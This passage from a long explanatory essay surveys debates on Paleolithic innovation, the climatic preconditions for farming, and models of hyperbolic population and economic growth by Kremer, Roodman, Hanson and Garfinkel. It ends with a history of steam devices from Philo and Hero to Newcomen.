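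Some techniques also arose in several places. One example is the backed tool, which has one edge deliberately blunted so that a finger or handle can press against it. *Back(s) to basics*, a 2024 review, reports such tools from more than 130,000 years ago in the Levant, central Africa and possibly southern Europe, where Neanderthals probably made them. Backing evidently didn't depend on a single species or mutation.

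The list of modern behaviors is now much less accepted as a test of whether ancient people had modern minds. *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage*, a 2025 study of a site in Lesotho, calls it largely discredited. *What made us "hunter-gatherers of words"* objects to the reasoning behind it, in which researchers infer that cave painters had modern language because the researchers cannot imagine painting without it. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examines the material culture of living hunter-gatherers. These people certainly have modern minds, so if their belongings would leave few traces, a sparse ancient site is poor evidence of a simpler mind.

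Modern minds may have been a latent capacity, like the oxygen in an example from *Expanding the causal menu*. A fire needs oxygen, but the oxygen was already there, so the match explains why the fire started when it did.

### Two advanced industries that ended

Southern Africa has the best-known cases of advanced techniques that appeared and then disappeared. On the usual dating, the Still Bay industry lasted from about 77,000 to 73,000 years ago. Its makers produced leaf-shaped points flaked on both faces. At Blombos, they heated the stone to make it easier to work and finished some points by pressing small flakes off instead of striking them off. The beads and engraved ochre from Blombos belong to the same industry.

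The Howiesons Poort followed, lasting from about 65,000 to 59,000 years ago. Its typical tools are small backed stone segments, which people fixed to handles or shafts. *Climate, Environment and Early Human Innovation* reports that archaeologists associate these segments with complex methods of hafting and hunting.

More than 45,000 years separate the end of the Howiesons Poort from the first farms. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 (c. 105 – 90 Ka) Lithic Industries at Blombos Cave* finds signs of older roots for the Still Bay in the layers beneath it. People also kept their skills and continued to invent after they stopped making Howiesons Poort tools. The Lesotho study describes the stone tools that came next as more varied than the uniform tools of the Howiesons Poort.

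It isn't certain that either industry was brief. *Refining Our Understanding of Howiesons Poort Lithic Technology* sets out two competing chronologies:

- Jacobs and colleagues dated sand grains from nine sites, using a method that measures how long ago the grains last saw light. They put the Howiesons Poort at 64,800 to 59,500 years ago, after a gap of about 7,000 years since the Still Bay.
- Tribolo and colleagues dated 39 burnt stones and 5 sediment samples from one site, Diepkloof. Their dates for the Howiesons Poort run from about 109,000 to 52,000 years ago, with margins of error of 5,000 to 10,000 years.

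The industry lasted about 5,300 years on the first chronology and 57,000 on the second. *The Still Bay and Howiesons Poort at Sibudu and Blombos* notes that the longer chronology would make these industries as long-lived as European ones from about the same time. The Still Bay and Howiesons Poort would look much less like short bursts of invention.

Researchers have proposed population, sea level and climate as reasons for the rise and fall of both industries. Each industry overlaps with a major shift in global climate, and some researchers think people developed new techniques to cope with unstable conditions. Others find that the inventions do not coincide with the instability.

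Population could also rise and fall, as in the model by Powell and colleagues. Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, reconstructed African populations over 200,000 years from ancient climates, 1,242 dated archaeological assemblages and the genomes of hunter-gatherers. In their model, the southern African population peaks about 80,000 years ago, shortly before the Still Bay. They caution that such a match does not show causation, and they list several innovations that do not fit. If the longer dating is right, the Howiesons Poort began more than 20,000 years before that peak. Timing cannot show which of these causes mattered until archaeologists settle the dates.

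### Why farming may have been impossible in the ice age

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that climate blocked farming until the end of the last ice age. The Pleistocene is the long epoch of repeated ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period of the last 11,600 years. Their argument runs as follows:

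1. In the last ice age, the climate swung sharply within decades as well as over thousands of years.
2. Dry conditions and low carbon dioxide also made plants grow poorly.
3. People who depended on a few crops would therefore have gone hungry too often.
4. Learning to live mainly on plants takes thousands of years, and the climate changed again before anyone could finish.
5. The Holocene brought warm, wet and stable conditions, which removed the barrier.
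6. Farming feeds more people from the same land, so farmers gradually displaced or converted their neighbors.

Greenland ice records temperature and dust in enough detail to show changes over about a decade. Both varied far more in the ice age than in the Holocene. Sediments off California show a similar contrast, with water temperature varying by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago but by only about 2°C in the Holocene.

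Bad weather still destroys about 10 percent of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues suggest that the droughts and floods we now see once a century might have come once a decade in the past. If such years occur independently, that increase raises the chance of two in a row within a 30-year period from 0.3 percent to 24 percent. Stored grain can feed a village from one harvest to the next, but it offers little protection against several failed harvests in a row.

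Hunter-gatherers could cope better when a food plant failed because they could switch to others. Those in California ate acorns from several kinds of oak and turned to less popular kinds when the favorites failed. This flexibility made it unlikely that anyone would concentrate on one species long enough to domesticate it.

Low carbon dioxide also made farming harder during the last ice age. The air held about 190 parts per million then, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Plants build their tissues from carbon dioxide, and within this range they grow faster when there is more of it. When it is scarce, leaves also need more pores to take in enough, and they lose more water through them. *Uncooling the planet* (2025) adds that yields from the wild relatives of many crops would have been low and unreliable, so cultivation offered little advantage over foraging.

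Even a century of mild climate might not have been long enough for people to develop farming. Plant foods are often low in protein and some are toxic, so people need time to work out a healthy diet. They also need time to develop new tools and a new division of labor. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, the change from light use of plants to village farming took about 4,000 years.

Richerson and colleagues cannot say whether drought, low carbon dioxide or unstable weather did most to prevent farming. They also had few detailed climate records from the tropics. If the weather was more stable in some valleys, their argument depends more on carbon dioxide, which was low everywhere.

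### How many times people invented farming

People in separate parts of the world began farming after the climate changed, as expected if climate had been the barrier. Richerson and colleagues count about ten independent origins, and *Let's go fishing* counts eleven or more. The main evidence that these were separate is that each region began with its own plants and had no farming neighbors. The evidence is weakest for New Guinea, where it consists of ditches that may have watered taro, and Amazonia, where it consists of microscopic plant remains.

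Richerson and colleagues give these dates, in years before the present:

| Region | Early steps | Farming |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | Villagers gather wild wheat and barley, 14,500 | From about 11,600 |
| Northern China | Intensive gathering and hunting, about 11,600 | Advanced by 8,500 |
| Mexico | Squash, about 10,000 | Maize and beans, about 6,000 |
| Eastern North America | – | Sunflower, squash and other local plants, about 6,000 |
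| Japan | Villagers rely heavily on wild plants, by 11,000 | First clear domesticated plants, after 3,000 |
| California | Intensive plant gathering, about 4,000 | None before European settlement |
| Australia | Intensive plant gathering, about 3,500 | None before European settlement |

Although the dates are spread over 5,000 years or more, they are close together compared with the time available. If each of eleven origins were equally likely to fall at any point in the last 50,000 years, the chance that all of them would fall in the last 12,000 years would be 0.24 to the power of 11, or less than one in a million.

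This does not prove that climate was the shared cause, because people everywhere descended from the same African ancestors and their cultures might have developed at similar speeds. The Americas help test this explanation, because people reached them much later than Asia or Australia. People in Mexico were growing squash by about 10,000 years ago, while Aboriginal Australians, who had lived among their local plants for at least 40,000 years, never took up farming. If time spent with local plants had determined when farming began, it should have begun much earlier in Australia.

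### The earlier warm period without farms

The most serious problem for the climate argument is the last interglacial, a warm period that began about 130,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* lived in Africa and the Levant more than 100,000 years ago, yet archaeologists have found no sign of farming or even intensive plant gathering from that time.

Richerson and colleagues offer two explanations for the absence of farming in the last interglacial. The first is that the climate may still have been too unstable. In Antarctic ice cores, earlier warm periods appear as short, sharp peaks, while the Holocene appears as a long plateau. But two neighboring Greenland cores give conflicting records of the last interglacial, and some northern records show a stable stretch from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the Holocene so far. During the last interglacial, carbon dioxide levels were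 also higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years, so low carbon dioxide cannot explain the absence of farming.

Their other reply is that people of that time were not yet mentally or culturally capable of farming. The mental explanation is harder to defend if McBrearty and Brooks are right that many modern behaviors were already developing in Africa. The cultural explanation is more plausible, because people could have had the necessary brains but lacked the inventions of the next 100,000 years.

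Either the climate of the last interglacial was less stable than it seems, or a stable climate was not enough for farming to begin. In the second case, climate may still have mattered in combination with accumulated skill. People 125,000 years ago would have gained little from a stable climate because they did not yet know how to exploit it. By 30,000 years ago people may have known much more, but the climate was not stable enough for them to use that knowledge.

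### Rival explanations for farming

In 1977, the archaeologist Mark Cohen proposed that population slowly built up until people had to farm. Richerson and colleagues reply that population fills the available land far too quickly. In the usual model, a population N grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K)

where r is its growth rate when food is plentiful and K is the largest number the land can support. The time it takes to go from a fraction z₀ of that maximum to a fraction z is

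t = (1/r) × ln[z(1 − z₀) / (z₀(1 − z))]

A population that can grow by up to 1 percent a year rises from 1 percent to 99 percent of its maximum in about 920 years. At that rate, ten thousand people would fill the whole Old World, at one person per square kilometer, in about 1,400 years. Even at 0.1 percent a year, the rise from 1 percent to 99 percent would take only 9,200 years. People would have felt population pressure repeatedly during the ice age, so pressure alone cannot explain why farming began only in the Holocene.

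Another proposal is that a crisis forced people to plant crops. The Levant was warm from about 14,500 to 12,900 years ago, and the Natufians settled in villages there. A cold spell called the Younger Dryas followed and lasted until about 11,600 years ago. Some archaeologists think it made wild food scarce, which drove the Natufians to begin cultivation. That may be right for the Levant, but about 15 similar cold spells during the ice age did not lead to farming, and most later origins of farming happened without such a cold spell.

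The economist Andrea Matranga emphasizes the seasons instead. Stronger contrasts between summer and winter would have encouraged foragers to store food and settle near their stores, which would have made farming easier. This fits the Levant, where villages came before crops, better than Mexico, where people began growing crops while still moving from place to place. Changes in the Earth's orbit had also produced strong northern seasons during the last interglacial, so the absence of farming then is a problem for this account too.

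Robert Braidwood, who excavated the early farming village of Jarmo in Iraq, was clearly right that people had to become familiar with local plants before they could farm. But learning alone does not explain why they made little progress toward farming in 30,000 years of the ice age and then developed it in about 4,000 years in the Near East.

Farming also requires rules about who owns the harvest, because few people will save seed and tend a field if their neighbors can take the crop. Renfrew argues that ideas of property developed with settled life, as people acquired houses, herds and fields that they could pass on. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* suggests that some foragers claimed salmon runs, hunting grounds and desert water sources, and stored some food, before farming began. Stable conditions may have encouraged such claims, since people who face frequent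 shortages have more reason to share. *Pathways to social inequality* describes this as a hypothesis and notes that researchers still disagree about how far climate caused the shift to farming. A better climate could therefore have led to farming partly by encouraging property claims, but no one has shown that property rules changed before farming began.

### An outside trigger or slow preparation

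The Younger Dryas comes close to testing what happens when the proposed trigger for farming is removed. When the cold returned, the Natufians went back to mobile hunting and gathering, and people in the region began to domesticate wheat and barley only after the cold ended. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so unstable weather probably caused part of the reversal. This reversal and the clustering of independent origins of farming are the strongest evidence for an outside trigger.

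People at Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, already ate many wild plants during the ice age, and the basic tools for processing plants existed at least 10,000 years before the Holocene. *Let's go fishing* reports growing evidence that people also tended wild cereals before the Holocene. This fits the climate argument well if they did so in the warm spell before the Younger Dryas. If they did so in the depths of the ice age, "impossible" is too strong a word, though farming could still have been too risky to live on.

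The wide range of dates at which farming began after 11,600 years ago also supports the idea that it required slow preparation. People in Mexico grew squash for about 4,000 years before maize and beans began to support a full farming economy. Even in the Fertile Crescent, early farming populations grew no faster than those of hunter-gatherers in western North America, according to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*. A better climate made farming possible in many regions, but it did not determine how quickly people adopted it. In Japan, the Jomon people had villages, large amounts of pottery and a diet rich in plants by 11,000 years ago, but they left no clear evidence of a domesticated crop until roughly 8,000 years later.

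## Whether population growth and invention fed each other

Farming fed more people from the same land, and any of them might come up with the next improvement. If population growth and invention reinforced each other in this way, growth could have sped up for thousands of years without any new cause. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modeled this feedback and tested it against population estimates that go back a million years.

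The model depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Only one farmer at a time can use a plow, but everyone can use the idea of a plow, and inventing it takes no more effort for ten million farmers than for ten. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from what each of them finds. This effect is much stronger than in Henrich's model of copying, where skill depends on the logarithm of the number of learners.

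### How the model leads to an explosion

Kremer's simplest version takes five steps:

1. Output depends on technology (A), population (p) and land. With land fixed, output = A × p^a, where a is less than 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is therefore A / p^(1 − a).
2. The economy is Malthusian. Whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back.
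3. Population therefore grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology. If a is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people.
4. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where g is inventiveness per person.
5. Combining steps 3 and 4, the growth rate of population is g × p / (1 − a).

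Population growth is thus proportional to population. If k stands for g/(1 − a) and the population starts at p₀, the solution is

p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − k × t) = 1 / [k × (T − t)]

where T = 1/(k × p₀) is the date at which population becomes infinite. Population is inversely proportional to the time left before T, so it doubles whenever the time left halves. A population with 800 years to go doubles in 400 years, then in 200, then in 100. Each doubling takes half the time that remained when it began.

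Step 4 is the easiest to doubt, since large, poor countries have often produced few inventions. Kremer replies that countries use one another's ideas. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses the inventions of at least as many people, so comparing countries in contact is a weak test of the model. Poverty could still make people less inventive, but Kremer calculates that a sudden rise in population would then slow invention only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, population grew because technology had improved, so people did not have to become poorer as their numbers rose.

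The economist Ester Boserup had argued earlier that people adopt new methods when they run short of food. Kremer objects that income and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. If need were the main driver, invention should have slowed as people became richer.

### How closely population followed the curve

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates and forecast that population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. Kremer presumes that they named the date as a joke. The table compares Kremer's population figures with the simplest curve of this kind, one that passes through the figure for 1960 and becomes infinite in 2026.

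| Year | Estimated population (millions) | Curve (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 17 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 28 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 66 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 98 |
| 1000 | 265 | 194 |
| 1500 | 425 | 379 |
| 1800 | 900 | 882 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,581 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 5,535 |

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, but from 1500 to 1990 it stays within 15 percent of Kremer's population estimates. It is four to six times too high for the time of the first farmers, and for 2020 it gives 33 billion people, more than four times the actual population.

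Kremer tested whether population grew faster when it was larger. Across 37 periods, population growth was 0.52 percentage points a year higher for each additional billion people, and differences in population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth. The link also holds for the period after 200 BCE alone. If technology had advanced at a constant rate regardless of population, growth should not have risen with population.

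The 92 percent figure overstates the fit, because the fast growth of the last two centuries dominates the calculation. If a population of 170 million in the year 1 had grown according to Kremer's estimate, it would have become infinite in about 1120. The estimate implies growth of 0.09 percent a year at the start, rising as the population grew, but actual growth averaged only 0.06 percent a year up to 1500.

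Growth after the Second World War is evidence against the idea that technology sped up by itself and population followed. Kremer finds that this would require each doubling of technology to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

### Five regions cut off by rising seas

A more direct test compares places that could not share inventions. When the ice melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that all five began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometer. If so, the larger regions had more people, and therefore more inventors, and should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when Europeans had just reached the Americas.

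| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Density the model predicts | Way of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match | The most advanced technology |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars in places |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | Hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | Hunting and gathering with fewer kinds of tool |
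| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | 0 | – | No survivors |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included, where the last people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls Tasmania's isolation the longest known in human history, so outside ideas can hardly have affected the result, at least there.

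Those odds don't account for differences other than size that could have put the regions in this order. People reached the Americas much later than Australia, and the regions had different climates and different plants and animals to domesticate. Australia and Tasmania also had similar population densities, although Australia is more than 100 times larger. The model does predict this, because population grows so slowly at first that neither place's density would have changed much from its starting level.

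The model does worse on the sizes of the gaps. It predicts about a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. To match the Old World, Kremer needs a value of k more than six times the one estimated from world population growth. With that value, the Old World's population would have become infinite in the 1570s. Kremer suggests that the starting population he assumed may have been too low and that sub-Saharan Africa perhaps belongs in a separate region, because so little technology crossed the Sahara. With both changes, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometer.

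Kremer also mentions two less isolated regions, Britain and Japan. Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after losing its land bridge, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. Kremer describes the early people of Japan as very primitive, but this does not fit the villages and pottery of the Jomon. The regional test is still valuable because it relies much less than the world series on guesses about ancient population growth. It supports a link between the number of people in contact and technology, but five regions are too few to show that invention rises in direct proportion to population.

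### Why the trend broke in the 1960s

To stay on a curve that ends in 2026, population has to grow each year by 1 divided by the number of years left. The required rate was 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.8 percent in 1990 and 17 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman.

Kremer's simplest version cannot explain this, because it assumes that population adjusts instantly to new technology. A fuller version limits how fast population can grow. Once technology improves faster than that limit, income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so population growth slows even without a shortage of food. Higher wages mean that parents, especially women, give up more income for the time they spend raising children, and parents also spend more on educating each child.

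This breaks the feedback at step 2. Technology still raises output, but higher output no longer produces more people. Open Philanthropy dates the break to about 1880, well before world population growth peaked, perhaps because birth rates fell first in the richer countries. It describes economic growth as roughly constant since about 1900, which theories based on this feedback would predict.

World output, however, kept speeding up for longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling took:

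| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The most recent doubling on the list had already taken more than 20 years when Christiano wrote, and it was still incomplete. Part of the speed-up after 1940 came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which can continue only until they have caught up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in how many children people have, unless machines could replace human labor.

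### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky discoveries, and an explosion might be avoidable once a model includes them. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tested this using gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The model adds two terms to Roodman's basic growth equation:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

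where y is output, s and B measure the feedback, and δ allows for steady losses, such as knowledge that people forget or equipment that wears out.

Shocks have lasting effects in this model. An epidemic that halves output also lowers later growth, because the economy has less to build on. Kremer's regression adds a separate error to each period but does not track how that error affects later periods. Roodman instead used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of processes that change at random from moment to moment, to calculate the probability of every possible level of output at one date, given the level at the date before. He then chose the values of s, B and δ that make the actual series most likely.

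Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, for data since 10,000 BCE. In Kremer's simplest model, B is 1 for population. Leaving aside losses and shocks, a B of 0.55 means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47 percent, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. With a B of 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

In Roodman's model, chance affects when the explosion happens but not whether it does. Of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the probability of no explosion is about 1 in 10^69.

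These figures assume the equation is right, and the standard error of 8 years does not include the chance that it is wrong. The equation is at least incomplete, since its estimates of growth are off for both the 19th century and recent decades. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, for example, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations.

The results also depend on which data go in:

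| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| World output since 1,000,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output since 1,000,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

In the version with yearly data after 1950, starting a million years ago also makes the real growth of the last 10,000 years very improbable. A simulated history that begins that early has a 97.8 percent chance of never exploding, and most such histories shrink toward nothing. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language may have changed how ideas spread, in which case no single set of numbers would describe the periods before and after it.

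### What an infinite forecast can mean

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop working before 2047. Roodman suggests three reasons why it would. Investments take time to pay off, but the equation assumes they do so at once. People would also change how much they save and invest as growth sped up. And production needs energy, which the sun and the Earth's interior supply at a limited rate. The delay in investments paying off would not, on its own, stop output from becoming enormous.

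In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output rose steeply, resources ran down, and output then fell to zero. Roodman therefore takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow much faster or collapse, not as a forecast for 2047.

The theoretical argument for instability is independent of the ancient data. In standard growth models, output grows at a constant rate only if the modeler assumes that some input, such as technology, grows at a constant rate by itself. If every input depends on output, growth generally either dies away or keeps accelerating. But income per person in the United States has grown fairly steadily since 1820, by about 1.7 percent a year. That is a serious problem for a theory that makes steady growth so unlikely, even if two centuries are a small part of history.

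### Growth in separate modes

Hanson's growth modes are an alternative to continuous acceleration. In the simplest version, total output is the sum of four exponentials:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

In this model, a fast-growing activity can exist for a long time before anyone notices its effect on the whole economy. If an activity starts as a millionth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, it needs about 20 doublings, or 300 years, to match the rest of the economy. The whole economy's growth rate then rises quickly, although the activity's own growth rate hasn't changed. Someone who looked for causes only in the years just before the acceleration would miss the start of this activity. Hanson notes that the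 number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, which is weak evidence that specialized scientific communication was the activity behind industrial growth.

The mode with a 58-year doubling time has no obvious meaning and seems to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson's preferred version drops it and has only three modes. It combines them with a formula like the production function used earlier for planes and pilots, so modes can replace or complement one another. Farming mostly replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labor, and the change was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, and the change to industry was gradual.

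To test the forecasts, Hanson refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the change to industry too late.

Both versions use output figures based on DeLong (1998), who inferred early income per person from population growth. The early figures therefore mostly reflect population history and are not independent evidence about output.

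If the next growth mode sped up growth by as much as earlier ones did, its doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in Hanson's preferred version. The range is narrow because it comes from only three past changes, one of which compares the growth of animal brains with that of human hunting economies. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that another great acceleration would still be plausible if growth came in separate modes, but concedes that there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a pattern.

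### Whether the early figures can settle the question

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argues that there is almost no evidence of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Much later figures are also uncertain. In the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

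Whether population growth accelerated between 10,000 BCE and 1500 depends on the estimate for the year 1. On Kremer's numbers, population grew by 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 and by 0.061 percent a year afterward. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 percent a year. Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, agrees that errors of this size are likely.

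Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700. The range for the exponent, which corresponds to Roodman's B, was about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes the value of 1 in Kremer's simplest model but is consistent with both exponential growth and slower kinds of hyperbolic growth.

Archaeological series avoid the guesswork in population histories by using the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate how many people lived in a region. Several show population surging for a time rather than growing steadily faster, and researchers usually link the surge to the start of intensive farming in the region. Garfinkel considers these series better grounded than Kremer's figures and at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth, but gives about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for this question. People who settle down and make different things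 may leave more datable remains even if their numbers stay the same.

The model may also overstate how much invention contributed to population growth. Farming populations grew by clearing land, spreading existing crops and animals to new places, and building up herds. After 1500, potatoes and maize from the Americas helped the Old World's population surge, a one-time increase that could be mistaken for part of a long acceleration.

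Garfinkel's main alternative to a noisy hyperbola is a one-off transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Farming economies relied on plants and animals for energy, most people worked the land, and organized research hardly existed. All of this changed within a few centuries, and growth may have moved to a higher range. Garfinkel considers the transition at least about as plausible as the hyperbola, but not clearly more so.

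Christiano replies that weak data are a reason for more uncertainty, not evidence that growth came in steps. A model with separate steps has more adjustable parameters, and it fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth rose over several centuries. The combined effect of many independent changes would be gradual, so a sudden step would require an explanation of why the causes changed together. Christiano also finds that simulations of continuous growth with random shocks produce surges much like those in the archaeological record.

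Garfinkel answers that the changes were probably connected, since economic historians often describe one as leading to another. Garfinkel also argues that no one should expect a transition lasting centuries to follow a simple curve. Both accounts remain possible for the period after 1500, because a slow transition and a continuous acceleration look much the same over 300 years.

Roodman replies that growth is hyperbolic for any exponent above 0, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 does not reject the general idea. Roodman also asks for an explicit account of the errors, because any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. But Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and thinks the archaeological evidence is the best part of Garfinkel's essay. Roodman has not seen a simple theory that explains why such episodes happen.

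### Whether ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simplest model assumes that a given number of people raise technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it already is. In 1992, Jones proposed dropping this assumption. In a general form of the equation,

yearly increase in A = g × p^c × A^f

c measures how strongly invention depends on the number of people, and f measures how much existing technology helps. If c and f are both 1, this is Kremer's step 4. If f is below 1, a constant population can still improve technology, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady growth then requires a growing population:

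growth rate of A = c × n / (1 − f)

where n is the growth rate of population. By combining long-run and modern data, Kremer obtains a c of 1.2 and an f of 0.4. Technology then grows twice as fast as population, so population growth of 1 percent a year supports technological growth of 2 percent. If population stops growing, technological growth fades toward zero.

Growth could have accelerated in the past even if ideas were becoming harder to find. Suppose each person adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, so that f is 0 and c is 1. In a Malthusian economy where a is two-thirds, the population growth rate is then proportional to population raised to the power of two-thirds. Growth is still hyperbolic because the rising number of inventors more than makes up for the shrinking percentage that each one adds.

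In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated how fast ideas have become harder to find. Roodman reports that their figure for the United States from 1930 to 2015 was 3.1, meaning that research effort has to rise by 3.1 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology to keep growth constant. If technology doubles, the same research effort therefore produces less than an eighth as much growth.

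Roodman recalculated the figure as 4.0 for a model in which research depends on spending. In that model, a constant level of output remains unstable until the figure reaches about 10, so falling research productivity alone need not prevent acceleration. But this version of the model also assumes that higher output leads to more people, machines and education. Since the fall in birth rates, higher output no longer leads to more people.

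Jones's account also has trouble explaining American growth. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. A larger share of the population may have gone into research, and Americans could also use inventions from a growing number of researchers abroad. Neither can offset slower population growth indefinitely, since the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent.

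The economist Thomas Philippon questions the expectation that productivity grows by a steady percentage each year. Across many countries and periods, Philippon finds that it has nearly always risen by a roughly constant amount each year, like the first row in the earlier table of growth patterns. A falling percentage rate therefore does not necessarily mean that researchers are adding less. Growth accelerated when the yearly amount jumped. Philippon's model places these jumps in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The first came shortly before Newcomen built his first engine.

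## From Archytas's dove to Newcomen's engine

Newcomen's engine of 1712 is a common example of an invention that came late. In the popular story, the Greeks had steam power about two thousand years earlier and did nothing with it. The story often starts with Archytas, a philosopher and general in the Greek city of Tarentum in southern Italy, who supposedly built a wooden dove that flew by steam in the 4th century BCE.

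The only ancient account of the dove comes from the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, who lived about five centuries later. He writes that weights balanced the dove and that air enclosed inside it made it move. Because he finds the story improbable, he quotes his teacher, Favorinus, who says only that Archytas made a flying wooden dove that did not take off again once it had landed. The passage does not mention steam, fire or water, so the dove is not evidence of early steam power even if it existed.

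### What people did with steam before 1700

In *The origins of the steam engine*, the historian Anton Howes starts instead with an experiment that Philo of Byzantium described in the 3rd century BCE. Heating the air in a closed vessel makes it expand and push water up a tube. When the air cools, it shrinks, and the water runs back.

Hero of Alexandria used both effects in the 1st century CE. One of his fountains dripped while the sun warmed it and refilled itself as it cooled. In another device, a fire on an altar drove water into a hanging bucket, whose weight pulled open temple doors. He also described the best-known ancient steam device, a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes through bent nozzles.

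The ball was one kind of aeolipile, a vessel that boils water and releases the steam through a narrow opening. The most common kind blew a jet, which people aimed at a flame to make a blowtorch for bending glass pipes and fine metalwork. People also used the jet to light damp wood. Kitsikopoulos (2016), in *Innovation and Technological Diffusion*, reports that aeolipiles were quite common by the early 1600s and that people used them to improve chimney draft. Several engineers proposed pointing the jet at a small wheel. Taqi ad-Din described a steam-driven roasting spit in 1551, and Giovanni Branca drew a steam-driven machine for crushing powders in 1629.

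Historians disagree about how continuous this tradition was. Kitsikopoulos describes about fourteen centuries of near silence after Hero, broken by a steam-blown organ in a church in Rheims in the 10th century, until Italian translations of Hero began to appear in 1547. Howes thinks people passed the devices down in manuscripts and kept developing them throughout the Middle Ages.

Without the dove, the supposed delay of two thousand years shrinks to about 1,650 years, from Hero to Newcomen. For at least the last part of that time, people were using steam jets for suitable jobs, but they lacked an engine that could do heavy work. The long delay was in using the other half of Philo's experiment. About 1,900 years passed before Savery patented a practical steam pump that drew water up by cooling.

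### Why the spinning ball was not an early version of the engine

Hero's ball turns because steam rushes out of the nozzles and pushes back on them, as water does in a lawn sprinkler, so the steam must be at a higher pressure than the air outside. Newcomen's atmospheric engine used steam at barely more than the pressure of the outside air and did its work when that steam condensed. Condensing steam shrinks to about 1/1,600 of its volume, which creates a partial vacuum. Someone who kept improving the ball would eventually have made a turbine, not Newcomen's engine.

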